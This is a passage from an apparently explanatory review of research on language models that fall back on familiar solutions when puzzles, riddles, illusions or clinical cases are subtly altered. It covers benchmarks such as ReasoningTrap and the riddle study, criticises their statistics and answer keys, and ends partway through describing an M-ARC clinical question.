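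Thinking doesn't help if the model notices the problem and carries on anyway. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 impossible tasks full of distracting numbers, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 55% of them. When GLM-5.1 recognised the trap, it still went ahead with the task 86% of the time. Wu and colleagues selected tasks that a strong model had failed, so these rates don't show how often such errors happen in ordinary use.

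### A borderline case

The car wash question fits part of the definition of template capture. The models apply a familiar solution, walking short distances, where it doesn't work, and at least some of them can identify the problem when asked about it differently. It doesn't fit the rest because there was no famous car wash puzzle with the answer "walk". That answer is old only in the sense that it is right for most short trips.

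The car wash error is in one way more like those in Luchins's experiments than the river crossing error is, because his participants had also learned a general rule, not the answer to a particular problem. But Luchins's extinction problem stated everything a person needed to solve it, whereas the car wash question leaves out the decisive fact that the car has to be there. A model may fail because the rule about short trips suppresses what it knows about car washes, or because it never works out that fact, which would be an ordinary failure of common sense.

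The question is now famous, which allows a cleaner test. Li and colleagues give the example of someone who is going to the car wash only to buy a gift card and can walk. If a model that has learned the viral question tells this person to drive, it could be recalling the answer to the original.

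## Old solutions in the written steps of reasoning models

A one-word answer such as "walk" shows little about how a model reached it. A long reasoning trace shows more, but it may only elaborate the familiar solution. Jang and colleagues built ReasoningTrap, a set of altered problems, to test whether long reasoning helps and whether the old solution appears in the trace.

### The infertile rabbits

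ReasoningTrap has 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. Of the mathematics problems, 34 come from the AIME, a hard American school competition, and 50 from MATH500, a standard set of competition problems. Each has an added condition meant to change the solution. The puzzles are much easier. In one, the task is to measure 3 gallons with jugs that hold 2, 3, 4 and 5 gallons, and the answer is to fill the 3-gallon jug.

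Another altered problem uses the rabbit puzzle behind the Fibonacci sequence. In the original, a newborn pair needs a month to mature and then produces a new pair every month, so the number of pairs goes 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. In the altered version the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never grows. One model treated "permanently infertile" as temporarily infertile and arrived at the Fibonacci sequence. This misreading restores the original puzzle, in which young rabbits can't breed yet.

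Jang and colleagues describe three patterns in such traces. In interpretation overload, the model keeps reinterpreting a condition that was already clear, and may drift from one reading to another. The rabbit example seems to fit this pattern. In input distrust, the model dismisses a condition it was given, as in the Tower of Hanoi answer. In partial instruction attention, the model usually follows only the last or most conspicuous instructions. The first two patterns should be visible in a trace, because the model has to mention a condition to reinterpret or dismiss it, but partial instruction attention may leave no sign.

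### The contamination ratio

To measure how much of the old solution a trace contains, Jang and colleagues compare its paragraphs with two reference solutions, one to the original problem and one to the altered problem. They use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs that are closer to the original solution. For a trace with paragraphs $p_1, \dots, p_n$, an original solution $s_o$ and an altered one $s_a$, it is

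$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{sim}(p_i, s_o) > \mathrm{sim}(p_i, s_a)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't.

In an invented ten-paragraph trace about the infertile rabbits, paragraphs 1 and 2 restate the puzzle and note that infertile rabbits don't breed, so they are closer to the altered solution. Paragraph 3 raises the possibility that the rabbits are just too young. Paragraphs 4 to 9 count pairs month by month and get the Fibonacci numbers. Paragraph 10 returns to the infertility, concludes that it must be temporary, and gives the old answer. If paragraphs 3 to 9 are closer to the original solution and paragraph 10 is not, the ratio is 7/10, or 70%.

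Jang and colleagues found that accuracy fell once the ratio passed about 40%. The trace in our example would have stayed below that if the model had dropped the Fibonacci sequence after three paragraphs. But the threshold describes a tendency across many traces and can't show whether a single trace ends in a correct answer. If paragraph 10 had instead rejected the whole calculation and answered that there is still one pair, the answer would have been correct and the ratio would still have been 70%.

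They also found that contamination grew along the traces that ended in wrong answers. This fits the idea that each familiar step makes the next one more likely. But some growth is inevitable, because a trace that reaches the old answer has to look like the original solution by the end.

### Scoring only the traces that register the condition

To set aside cases in which the model missed the changed condition, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read the first 15 paragraphs of each trace and judge whether any of the steps resembled the correct solution. Their main score, p-pass@1, is the accuracy among traces that pass this check. If $r_i$ is 1 when trace $i$ passes and $c_i$ is 1 when its answer is correct, then

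$$\text{p-pass@1} = \frac{\sum_i r_i c_i}{\sum_i r_i}.$$

DeepSeek V3 passed the check on 78% of its traces for the altered AIME problems. The answer was correct in 54.7% of the traces that passed, compared with 45.6% of all its traces.

The table compares models that write long reasoning traces with counterparts that don't. The counterparts also wrote out some steps, because every model's prompt included an instruction to reason step by step.

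| Without long reasoning | With long reasoning | Altered AIME, without | Altered AIME, with | Altered puzzles, without | Altered puzzles, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B | 59.1 | 49.2 | 40.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | thinking on | 45.1 | 33.3 | 74.3 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking off | thinking on | 46.2 | 24.1 | 74.2 | 38.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 | 54.7 | 49.1 | 66.2 | 51.7 |
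| ChatGPT-4o | o3-mini | 38.3 | 36.9 | 63.6 | 59.3 |
| ChatGPT-4o | o4-mini | 38.3 | 31.3 | 63.6 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | thinking on | 58.6 | 50.5 | 70.1 | 69.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | thinking on | 57.8 | 57.0 | 80.0 | 65.9 |

The reasoning model scores lower in every row, but many of the gaps are too small to be strong evidence. On the AIME problems, the scores of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and QwQ-32B each have an error of about 7 points, roughly one standard error for 34 problems. The difference between their scores therefore has an error of about 10 points, which is as large as the difference itself. By the usual rule of two standard errors, the reasoning model is clearly worse only for Qwen3-235B on the AIME problems, and for both Qwen3 models, DeepSeek and Claude on the puzzles. Comparing the models problem by problem would be more precise, since they all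 got the same problems.

The agreement across rows is some evidence of a real effect, but the rows aren't independent, and o3-mini beat ChatGPT-4o on the MATH500 problems by 49.6 to 42.9. The OpenAI rows are weak evidence in any case, because o3-mini and o4-mini differ from ChatGPT-4o in more than the length of their reasoning. OpenAI also hides their full traces, so the judge presumably saw only what came with the answer. The judge passed just 40% of o4-mini's puzzle responses, and nearly a quarter of o4-mini's correct answers came from responses that the judge said had missed the point.

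The score is also biased against models that register conditions more often. If a model registers a condition only when it is obvious, its p-pass@1 is calculated on the easier problems. On the puzzles, QwQ registered the condition in 98% of traces and Qwen2.5 in 73%. QwQ had a slightly lower p-pass@1 but solved more puzzles overall, 38% against 30%.

This bias can't explain the results for Qwen3-32B. Turning on thinking mode lowered its plain accuracy on the puzzles from 68% to 37%, even though it registered the condition more often. This is the strongest evidence in ReasoningTrap that long reasoning can hurt accuracy, but it comes from one family of models. Accuracy fell almost as much for Qwen3-235B and hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

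### Wrong answers in the key

Three of the six altered mathematics problems that Jang and colleagues print as samples have a faulty answer. One asks for all real solutions of

$$\frac{x^2+2x+1}{x^2-1} = 2, \quad x \neq 1.$$

The printed answer is 3 or −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so the only solution is 3. Another asks for the smallest positive value of $(abc - def)/(ghi)$, where the letters are the numbers 1 to 9 in some order and the first six are consecutive integers. The printed answer is 1/36. A smaller value comes from using 1 to 6 for the first six letters:

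$$\frac{2 \times 3 \times 5 - 1 \times 4 \times 6}{7 \times 8 \times 9} = \frac{6}{504} = \frac{1}{84}.$$

The third faulty problem is to find the least value of $a + b$, where $b$ can be any number greater than 1. No least value exists, because $b$ can always be a little closer to 1.

Six samples are too few to estimate the error rate for all 84 problems, but others have also found the set unreliable. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026) reuses ReasoningTrap after removing near-duplicates and items whose answers are ambiguous or ill-defined, which left 52 of the 84 mathematics problems and 33 of the 80 puzzles.

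Such faults could lower the scores of reasoning models in particular, because a model gets no credit for checking whether −1 is allowed or for searching long enough to find 1/84. The mathematics results are therefore weaker evidence than their error margins suggest, and the puzzle results deserve more weight because the puzzles have simpler intended answers.

### Cutting the trace short

If long traces elaborate the old solution, stopping them early should help. Jang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B by ending its reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and inserting a sentence that made it answer at once. They also tried three hints telling the model that the problem contained no typos and that it had to follow the instructions. The table shows p-pass@1 for the lowest and highest token limits and for the most successful hint.

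| Qwen3-32B | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH500 | Original MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 33.3 | 75.4 | 34.6 | 88.0 |
| Cut off at 2,000 tokens | 53.7 | 31.1 | 51.3 | 68.7 |
| Cut off at 10,000 (AIME) or 6,000 (MATH500) | 39.8 | 57.6 | 40.8 | 82.5 |
| Best hint | 45.3 | 81.4 | 46.9 | 88.8 |

The early cut-off improved performance on the altered problems but ruined it on the original AIME problems, which need long calculations. To use it well, a user would have to know in advance which kind of problem they had, and would then hardly need the cut-off.

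The best hint looks more useful, raising the score by about 12 points on both altered sets without lowering it on the originals. All three hints helped at least a little on both altered sets, though Jang and colleagues correctly stress that the model still showed the same rigidity. The size of the gain is uncertain because each score has an error of 6 to 8 points.

More reasoning sometimes helps on the same problems. When o4-mini's reasoning effort went from low to high, its p-pass@1 on the altered MATH500 problems rose from 39 to 53.

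Cut-off traces can also mislead researchers. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tests an open model on a version of the car wash question. In the first run, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, thinking seemed to reduce wrong answers. But 31 of the 35 responses counted as giving no answer had hit the limit. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the benefit disappeared.

### Longer reasoning on other tasks

Trivial questions that resemble famous problems give a cleaner test of how reasoning length affects accuracy. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) wrote such questions for *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In one, there is a 50.7% chance that at least two of the *n* people in a room share a birthday, and the model must say how many rooms there are. The answer is one. The models typically began by writing that the problem resembled the birthday paradox, then attempted the complicated solution. Claude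 Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 got less accurate as the researchers asked for more reasoning. When the researchers added irrelevant puzzle sentences, accuracy tended to rise, most of all for o3, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise.

When researchers don't control the length of a model's reasoning, it is less clear whether longer reasoning causes errors. In a related counting task with five distracting sentences, R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest responses and 30% in its longest. Accuracy didn't fall this way when Gema and colleagues set the reasoning budget, so R1 may have written more because it was already having trouble with the problem.

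Results on harder problems are more favourable to reasoning models. For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), mathematically trained PhD students altered 279 difficult competition problems in two ways. A simple edit left the old method valid, while a hard edit required a new, more difficult one. The reasoning model o1-mini solved 94% of the originals, 95% of the simple edits and 78% of the hard ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 65%, 58% and 39%. The reasoning model lost less on the hard edits, but their added difficulty would lower scores even without template capture.

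One of Claude's errors shows how a trace can mention a new condition and then lose it. Ten people sit around a table, and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations in a set order. The first and second presenters have to be neighbours, and so do the second and third. Claude stated both conditions, concluded that the three must sit in consecutive seats, and gave the original answer:

$$\frac{10}{\binom{10}{3}} = \frac{1}{12}.$$

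Its conclusion is true but incomplete. The second presenter also has to sit in the middle, which happens in a third of the orders, so the answer is 1/36. A judge that only checks whether the conditions appear early would pass this trace.

Huang and colleagues read 20 errors on problems whose easier versions the model had solved, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorised methods. The samples are very small, and a model that makes fewer errors overall can have a larger share of this kind without making more of them.

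*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning models cope better with altered questions about what other people believe. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) finds that going back over earlier steps helps models with arithmetic under unusual rules but hurts them on factual questions, and that whether they do this depends more on irrelevant wording than on the structure of the problem. Long reasoning seems to help when the model uses it to test its first idea, but we can't tell whether it did from the length of the trace alone.

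### Phantom Recall

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues looked more closely at individual steps. Their test set has 25 well-known puzzles and 149 altered versions. Models got almost all the originals right, but the best, o3, solved only 59.7% of the altered versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46.3% and GPT-4o 29.5%. These models all date from mid-2025 or earlier.

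Scores rose from 44 puzzles with GPT-4o to 89 with o3, from 72 with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 87 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 69 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 81 with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers attribute these gains to thinking, but each comparison is between different models, so thinking can't explain all of the improvement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still solved 25 puzzles that Sonnet 4 got wrong.

To find where reasoning goes wrong, annotators split each trace into steps and each step into a premise and a conclusion. This gives four classes:

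| | Correct conclusion | Wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct premise** | Logically sound step | Deductive failure |
| **Wrong premise** | Fortuitous correctness | Compounded failure |

A fifth class, the declarative statement, covers steps that only repeat a clue or an earlier result. Annotators also record faults in premises, such as misrepresenting the puzzle, assuming something the puzzle doesn't state, or carrying over an earlier mistake. Faults in conclusions include failing to eliminate wrong candidates.

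GPT-4o then applied the scheme to 50 traces from five smaller open models. About half the steps were sound, 17% to 19% were declarative, and a quarter to a third were deductive or compounded failures. GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators 71% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other 89% to 93%. If the 71% refers to the five main classes, two judges assigning labels at random in these proportions would agree about 30% of the time. GPT-4o's labels are clearly better than chance, but not reliable enough to support the small differences between models, which are at most five percentage points for faults in premises.

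### Valid steps towards the wrong answer

In the original puzzle, three ants sit at the corners of a triangle, and each picks a random direction and walks along an edge. They avoid colliding only if all three go the same way, which happens in 2 of 8 cases, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In one altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the intended answer is zero. GPT, Gemini and Claude all answered 3/4. One of them explicitly replaced the phrase with "randomly pick a direction".

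That replacement is a faulty premise, but the steps after it follow correctly because they correctly solve the original problem. Template capture may therefore produce a trace with one bad step and many good ones, which will look better on a count of faulty steps than a muddled attempt to reason through the problem. GPT-4o is also instructed to assume that the premise is true when it judges the conclusion, so it could count valid reasoning from the misread phrase as fortuitous correctness, even though that reasoning leads to a wrong answer.

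Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say that phantom recall dominates the errors, but their classification can't establish this because none of its five classes is for steps recalled from another puzzle. Their individual examples are better evidence. In one, a condemned man has to choose between a room with raging fires in a fireplace, a room of trained gunmen, and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the usual riddle, the lions haven't eaten for years and are therefore dead. All three models chose the lions, and Claude defended this old answer with the false claim that lions "cannot survive that long" without food.

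The intended answer to that puzzle is the first room, because the fire is in a fireplace, but this is debatable because the puzzle describes the room as full of fire. The ants' wording is also odd. In another puzzle, a dog crosses a river with dry fur, and the marking rules accept only the explanation that the dog is bald, however plausible the alternatives. The scores therefore count as wrong some answers that a reasonable person might defend, but a defensible choice of room wouldn't make the claim about lions true.

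The researchers prompted the models not to use memorised solutions or unstated assumptions, to read the problem twice, and to check the answer against the original question. The five open models improved somewhat, by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points, and the researchers report a gain of about 10% for the closed ones. They refined the prompt by testing it on benchmark problems, so the gains may be smaller on puzzles not used to design it.

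### Looking for capture without a known original

The contamination ratio comes closer than these step classes to measuring template capture, because it compares a trace with a particular old solution. But a resemblance to that solution can be harmless. One altered problem in ReasoningTrap asks for the minimum of $x^4 + 4y^2 + 4z^4$ for positive numbers with $xyz = 2$ and $x = 1$. Substituting $y = 2/z$ leaves $1 + 16/z^2 + 4z^4$. The printed solution uses calculus, but the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, a standard tool for problems of this form, works just as well:

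$$\frac{8}{z^2} + \frac{8}{z^2} + 4z^4 \geq 3\sqrt[3]{256} = 12 \cdot 2^{2/3}.$$

A trace that used the inequality could resemble a solution to the original problem more than the printed one and still be entirely correct.

The ratio also needs an original problem with a written solution. The car wash question has neither, so the ratio can't be used on its traces. In one careful-looking trace from *Committed Before Reasoning*, the model considers walking speed, weather and effort, mentions that the car might already be near the car wash, and moves on without settling where the car is.

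A model can also distort a condition without drawing on a familiar problem. In *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) gave six reasoning models graph colouring problems, in which connected points must have different colours. The models often added connections that weren't in the prompt and didn't come from any famous problem, and these accounted for a significant fraction of every model's wrong answers. The same general weakness could be responsible when a model misstates a condition in an altered puzzle, unless the misstatement restores the original, as with the rabbits.

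In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) measure memorization without needing an original problem for comparison. For each token, they compare the probabilities of the model's 20 most likely candidates with how often those candidates occur alongside the same context in the training text. A close match suggests that the model is following familiar wording. In the first faulty step of wrong traces, this influence came most often from the words immediately before the wrong token, which accounted for up to 67% of wrong tokens.

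The method requires access to the training text, so the study used OLMo 2, one of the few models whose developers have published that text in searchable form. The method also detects familiar phrases rather than familiar solutions, so it can miss an old method that a model reuses in entirely new words. Every measure of this kind also depends on how closely the trace reflects the computation behind the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) warns against assuming a close match, because correct answers often come with invalid steps.

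## Riddles with the trick removed

Most tests of altered puzzles don't include people, so they can't show whether people would make the same mistakes. In June 2026, Fascendini and colleagues gave people and models the same set of riddles.

In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. This is possible because Friday is his horse's name. If he leaves on Monday instead, the riddle has no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still brings up the horse is giving the answer to the original riddle.

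The researchers took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick, keeping the sentence length and structure. In their cowboy riddle, the cowboy arrives on Sunday and stays one night. He leaves on Sunday in the original and on Monday in the altered version. In another riddle, six people each take one egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is left in the basket, because the last person took the basket with the egg still in it. In the altered version, only five people take an egg.

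Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. One hundred adults from Princeton University's participant pool each answered three genuine riddles and three altered ones on paper, with no time limit. Each question got about ten human answers.

### Opposite results for people and models

The models solved 84.9% of the genuine riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People solved 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones.

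These figures come from a more lenient scoring rule that the researchers added later. They had planned to accept only one intended answer per question, but found that some other answers also worked. The cowboy who stays one night, for example, could arrive at midnight as Sunday begins and leave later that morning. Under the original strict rule, people solved 36.7% of the genuine riddles and 77.4% of the altered ones. Changing a scoring rule after seeing the answers can bias a result, but here the pattern for people is the same under both rules, and so is the pattern for models.

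The permissive scoring sometimes accepts the old answer to an altered riddle. In one original riddle, a prisoner will be hanged if he lies and beheaded if he tells the truth. He saves himself by saying "I'll be hanged", which makes both punishments contradictory. In the altered version he goes free if he tells the truth, so any true statement will do, but the answer key also accepts the old answer. The 50.7% therefore includes some answers in which a model used the trick anyway. The key is also too strict in places, such as when it accepts only 25 December as the end of Christmas, although the Christmas season traditionally ends in January. A few such questions can't explain a gap of 34 points.

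The table shows each model's results. The share of altered riddles answered with a trick is an estimate from the researchers' statistical model, and the last column comes from a separate memory test.

| Model | Genuine riddles solved | Altered riddles solved | Altered riddles answered with a trick | Originals recited almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 3% | 43% |
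| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 37% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 42% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 36% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 63% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 59% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 68% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 64% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 78% | 43% |

Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most original riddles and the fewest altered ones. Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model from the same company, did much better on the altered riddles. Excluding Gemini 3.1 Pro, the three models that did best on the altered riddles did worst on the originals. In chess, by contrast, the strongest players were best at resisting the familiar solution.

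Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't fit this pattern. It solved more of the riddles than people did in both versions, and it hardly ever looked for a trick that wasn't there. Hidden reasoning may partly explain this. Fascendini and colleagues state that no model used extended reasoning, but they explicitly switched it off only for Qwen and left the other models on their default settings. Google's Pro models ordinarily use extended reasoning by default. But that would also apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved only 47% of the altered riddles, so hidden reasoning can't fully explain the result.

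Models used a trick in 49.7% of their answers to the altered riddles, compared with 11.6% of people's answers. Of the models' errors on these riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick, but this figure is less informative because it is hard to get the question about the five people and six eggs wrong in any other way.

Fascendini and colleagues argue that the models aren't checking whether the question needs a trick, though they accept that the models may be making a reasonable statistical guess. A defender of the models could argue that "How is this possible?" implies a puzzle, and that questions in this form nearly always have a trick. But people read the same misleading question and usually gave the plain answer, which supports the researchers' argument.

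### Does a model do worse on riddles it remembers?

To find out which riddles the models had memorized, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. They scored each continuation from 0 to 1 by the longest sequence of words that it shared, in order, with the real ending. A score of 0.8 or more counted as almost word for word. They chose 40% after a pilot, because a shorter opening often didn't identify the riddle, and a longer one left little to complete except a stock question such as "How is that possible?"

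All nine models could recite the riddle about an echo, which speaks without a mouth and hears without ears. None could recite some of the others. The researchers then tested whether a model's recall of a riddle predicted its accuracy, using a regression of this form for each version:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \alpha + \beta R_{mr} + u_m + v_r$$

Here $R_{mr}$ is how well model $m$ recited riddle $r$, measured in standard deviations. The terms $u_m$ and $v_r$ account for differences in model ability and riddle difficulty. Each extra standard deviation of recall multiplies the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by $e^\beta$, the odds ratio.

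For each additional standard deviation of recall, the odds ratio for a correct answer was 1.43 on the genuine riddles and 0.76 on the altered ones. These effects are modest. One more standard deviation would raise an 85% chance of solving a genuine riddle to 89% and lower a 50% chance of solving an altered one to 43%.

Models do especially badly on the altered versions of the riddles they know best. This is better evidence of template capture than the gap in accuracy, which could also arise because the edits made the riddles confusing, or because models treat anything that sounds like a riddle as one. Neither explanation predicts that models will do worse on altered riddles when they know the originals better. If some riddles were just clearer to a model than others, it should do better on both versions of the riddles it recalls.

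The result is less certain than the published confidence interval of 0.64 to 0.90 suggests. There are only 270 recall scores, one for each pair of model and riddle, but the regression treats a model's ten answers to the same question as independent. If each model gave the same answer all ten times, the standard errors should be about three times as large, and neither odds ratio would be clearly different from 1. The answers presumably varied somewhat, so the true uncertainty lies between the two.

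The evidence is also correlational, because nobody controlled which riddles were in the models' training data. Data that contains a riddle many times probably also contains many jokes and discussions based on it, and training on these could make a model respond as if there were a trick, even if it never retrieves the riddle's answer. Researchers could test the cause directly by training two copies of a small model, including the original riddle in the data for only one, and giving both the altered version.

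Memory of the wording can't explain all the failures either. Qwen could reproduce only one of the 30 riddles but still failed half of the altered ones. It may have learned the answers without the exact wording, or a general habit of looking for tricks in riddles. This habit would be closer to the general rule Luchins's participants practised than to a memorised solution. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because every altered riddle has a well-known original. Tests using new questions that sound like riddles but have neither a trick nor an original could separate them.

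### Are the two failures really opposites?

Fascendini and colleagues conclude that models overuse inventive answers, while people overuse literal ones. This accurately describes the averages, but the two kinds of failure probably have different causes.

When people failed a genuine riddle, they had taken it literally 57.6% of the time. Most of the other errors were presumably failed attempts to find the trick, which show no preference for literal reading. Some of the riddles are also hard to guess. One asks whether a circle, a square or a triangle is the largest, and the answer is the triangle because its name has the most letters. A person who hasn't heard this riddle might easily miss it without having any bias.

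The models, however, had already memorized many of the riddles, so their 84.9% partly measures memory. The human 50.5% mostly measures how well people solve unfamiliar riddles.

The researchers excluded eight answers from people who already knew the riddle. This makes sense for measuring human reasoning, but it removes the people most comparable to the models. Someone who has known for years that the horse's name is Sunday might well give that answer even when the altered riddle has the cowboy leave on Monday. The remaining participants had no practised solution to overcome, so their success on the altered riddles doesn't show that people resist a mental set better than models do. A fairer comparison would be to teach people the 30 original riddles and test them on the altered versions some weeks later.

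People also had unlimited time, while the models had to answer briefly and without extended reasoning, apart from any hidden thinking. In the water jar experiments, children and students became much more rigid when they had to hurry.

In *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that models are bad at riddles they don't know, which is evidence against the idea that they are inclined towards inventive answers. They tested 38 models from 2023 to 2025 on Japanese children's riddles, which depend on puns, readings of numbers or the parts of written characters. A well-known riddle of this kind is "Which *pan* can't you eat?" *Pan* is Japanese for bread, and the answer is a frying pan.

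On 120 of these riddles, 126 people averaged 52.9%, almost the same as the Princeton participants on the English riddles. Models without reasoning averaged 7.6% and reasoning models 17.6%. Only GPT-5, the newest model in the test, came within the margin of error of the human average. Most of these models failed genuine riddles too, far more often than people did.

The comparison isn't exact, because the models were older and Japanese wordplay may be especially hard for them. But language is unlikely to be the only obstacle. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) collects 6,191 original riddles that people wrote in their own languages. Translating riddles from five of the hardest communities into English closed only about a fifth of the accuracy gap between them and communities whose languages have plenty of training text.

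The models' traces for the Japanese riddles also differ from those for the English ones. In 5% to 39% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, the trace contained the right answer but the model gave another. Mizumoto and colleagues call this verification failure. They counted any trace in which the correct word appeared, so in some cases the model may have mentioned the word without considering it as an answer. Still, the models apparently had trouble recognising a good answer when they found one, whereas with a famous riddle they could rely on having seen the answer before.

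### Illusions that aren't there

Before the riddles, *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tried a similar experiment with pictures, taking ten famous visual illusions and removing the illusion from each. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equally long lines make the lines seem to have different lengths. In Ullman's version, one line is much longer than the other. Another picture shows an ordinary duck instead of the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit.

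Ullman tested eight models that accept images. The three best at recognising the real illusions, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, also described most of the altered pictures as illusions. When the question began with "In the following visual illusion", they described all or nearly all of the altered pictures that way. This second result is weaker evidence, because the question falsely called the pictures illusions and the models may have just followed its wording.

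The experiment also included control pictures to check that the models could judge properties such as length and brightness in simple cases. But the three models also called some of these pictures illusions, including a plain picture of horizontal lines, so the controls can't establish that the models had this basic ability. They do suggest that a picture can trigger the familiar answer without looking much like a famous illusion. The wording of the questions may be enough, since people often ask whether square A or square B is brighter when they show someone the original illusion.

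Ullman didn't test people because he assumed they would see the altered pictures correctly. But he expected that some people who know the originals might glance at an altered version and say "oh I know this one", then notice their mistake when they looked more closely. These people would have the practised answer that the participants in the riddle experiment lacked.

More recent models seem much better at this. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) included control images in which one side really was 10% larger. Claude Haiku chose the larger side 77% of the time with thinking off and always with thinking on. Claude Sonnet was right at least 99% of the time in both modes. The images differ from Ullman's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a 10% difference is much subtler than the differences he used.

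### Newer models with reasoning switched on

No one seems to have repeated the riddle experiment with extended reasoning switched on for every model. *Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024), a collection of slight variations on famous riddles and thought experiments, would be another natural test. In one variation, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who are already dead, and pulling the lever would send it towards one who is alive. There don't seem to be any published scores on this collection for models from the second half of 2026, so the best available evidence comes from related tests.

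SimpleBench is a set of multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of them with misleading details. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, the benchmark has 213 questions with six options each, and each model answers every question five times. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, scored 41.7%. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists September 2026 scores of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro.

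The human average on SimpleBench is 83.7%, but only nine people took the test, answering 25 questions each. This gives a standard error of at least 2.5 points, so the best models and people are about level. SimpleBench has no original versions of its questions to compare with, so we can't tell how many of the remaining errors are answers to the original versions.

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how consistent the models are. It has 544 very easy questions in groups of four close variants. It includes a starting question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and all the variants in a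 group, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. The best score by this standard was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

A model can therefore solve one version of an easy problem and fail a close variant, or the same question on another attempt. But most of these lapses don't look like template capture. Across the whole test, 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception questions, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. Extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text questions.

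The best models of late 2026 seem to make this kind of error only occasionally on simple text questions when they have time to reason. They are more likely to make it on harder tasks, as Wu and colleagues found with their impossible everyday tasks.

The effect is moderate on programming problems. *AlgoBench* (2026) pairs each original problem with one whose constraints rule out the old algorithm. Across five models, the share solved on the first attempt fell by an average of 16% on the altered problems. Template capture probably explains only part of this drop, because the new algorithm may be harder to find. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell back on the old algorithm 3.6% of the time when it saw only the altered problem, and 30% of the time when the prompt also included the most similar original problem.

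## Clinical cases with one decisive detail changed

Doctors learn to associate each disease with a typical set of findings. These associations usually help, but they can cause a misdiagnosis when one detail of a case points to something else. Language models learn the same associations from medical text. M-ARC and MedEinst are two sets of cases that test whether models can reject a familiar diagnosis when the evidence is against it.

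### A brain scan for a patient without a brain

*Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents the medical abstraction and reasoning corpus (M-ARC), a set of 100 multiple-choice questions. The questions look like those in the American medical licensing exam, but the usual response to a familiar cue is wrong. Some contain a fact that rules out the usual conclusion. In others, a common treatment is tempting but the doctor should first find out more, or a measurement that would usually be alarming is nearly normal for that patient.

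In one question, a lethargic 40-year-old has the invented "Nobrain syndrome", meaning he has no brain. He is on life support and takes warfarin and aspirin, which make bleeding more likely. His EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, lacks a rhythm that healthy people show. The options are a CT scan for bleeding in the skull, an MRI for a stroke, another EEG, plasma and vitamin K to reverse the warfarin, or taking more history.

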